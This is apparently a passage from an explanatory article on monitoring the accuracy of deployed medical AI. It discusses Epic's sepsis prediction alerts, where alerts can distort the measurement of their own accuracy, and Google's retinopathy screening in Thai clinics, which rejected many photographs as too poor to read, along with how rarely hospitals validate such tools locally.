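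Errors are hard to count once staff act on the alerts. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert appears correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring, but each hospital had already been using alerts from the old version, which might have distorted the earlier rates in the same way.

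The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per alert. The 13% to 26% in the table are shares of patients, but nurses deal with individual alerts. Staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

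### An image check in Thai clinics

In Thailand, the developers of an eye-screening system had foreseen the condition that failed. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and the country had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. In 11 clinics, Google installed a deep-learning system that could give a result in under ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests.

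The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and made it reject any image below a set standard. This is a check for unfamiliar inputs, like the one engineers would recommend for the factory camera. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections in several clinics caused further delays, because the system had to upload each image before analysing it. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

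When the system rejected an image, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Previously, staff had sent the photograph away, so the patient didn't have to travel. The trip was hard for patients who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and they were frustrated, especially when they believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Even so, some of the rejected images may have been too poor for a reliable diagnosis, and a system that accepted all of them might have missed disease.

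Nurses could see the rejections as they happened. Google's researchers learned how serious they were by watching clinics at work and interviewing nurses over several months. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce. An accuracy figure calculated only from accepted images would not have revealed this problem. If the system rejects images from 21 of 100 patients and is 90% accurate on the rest, only about 71 of the 100 get a correct result.

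Image quality was already on the list, so adding more conditions would not have helped and could have made things worse. If the developers had added 12 checks that each independently rejected 2% of ordinary images, the checks together would have rejected 21.5% of those images. The developers lacked an estimate of how often the image-quality condition would fail in a busy clinic, and a good plan for the patients affected. Similarly, Waymo's engineers had listed dark traffic lights, but apparently not the number of cars that would need help at once.

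In a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, specialists reviewed every image as a further safeguard. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients recruited between December 2018 and March 2020. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred, for reasons that included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

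Specialists could review every image to provide the true answers that error monitoring needs, but this would use up the time the system was supposed to save them. Thailand aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million people, which is 13,500 for each specialist. Checking a random sample of one image in 50 would require 270 reviews per specialist. That would be enough to detect a large rise in errors nationwide, but it could easily miss a fault in one clinic.

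### What hospitals check in practice

Someone found the problem in each of these cases, usually through a research project. The Scottish researchers had three years of images, records of which women later developed cancer, and help from the program's maker. They warned that many screening centres would struggle to collect enough data to adjust a threshold, or would lack the technical skill to do so. The University of Michigan had researchers who could test Epic's model on tens of thousands of hospital stays.

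Ordinary practice appears to be less thorough. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 survey-based article on US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. A hospital that skips validation has no measured error rate to compare with later results. It may still notice a sudden increase in alerts, as the nurses did in 2020, but it is unlikely to notice a model that has missed two-thirds of its cases since it was installed. Even hospitals that check have no standard way to separate a change in the model's accuracy from a change in how doctors respond to it.

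Even when people notice a problem, they may not act on it. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its model. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan results appeared. Some may have had good local reasons. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. An organisation where the model performs near the top of that range could reasonably keep it, but would have to test it on its own patients to know that.
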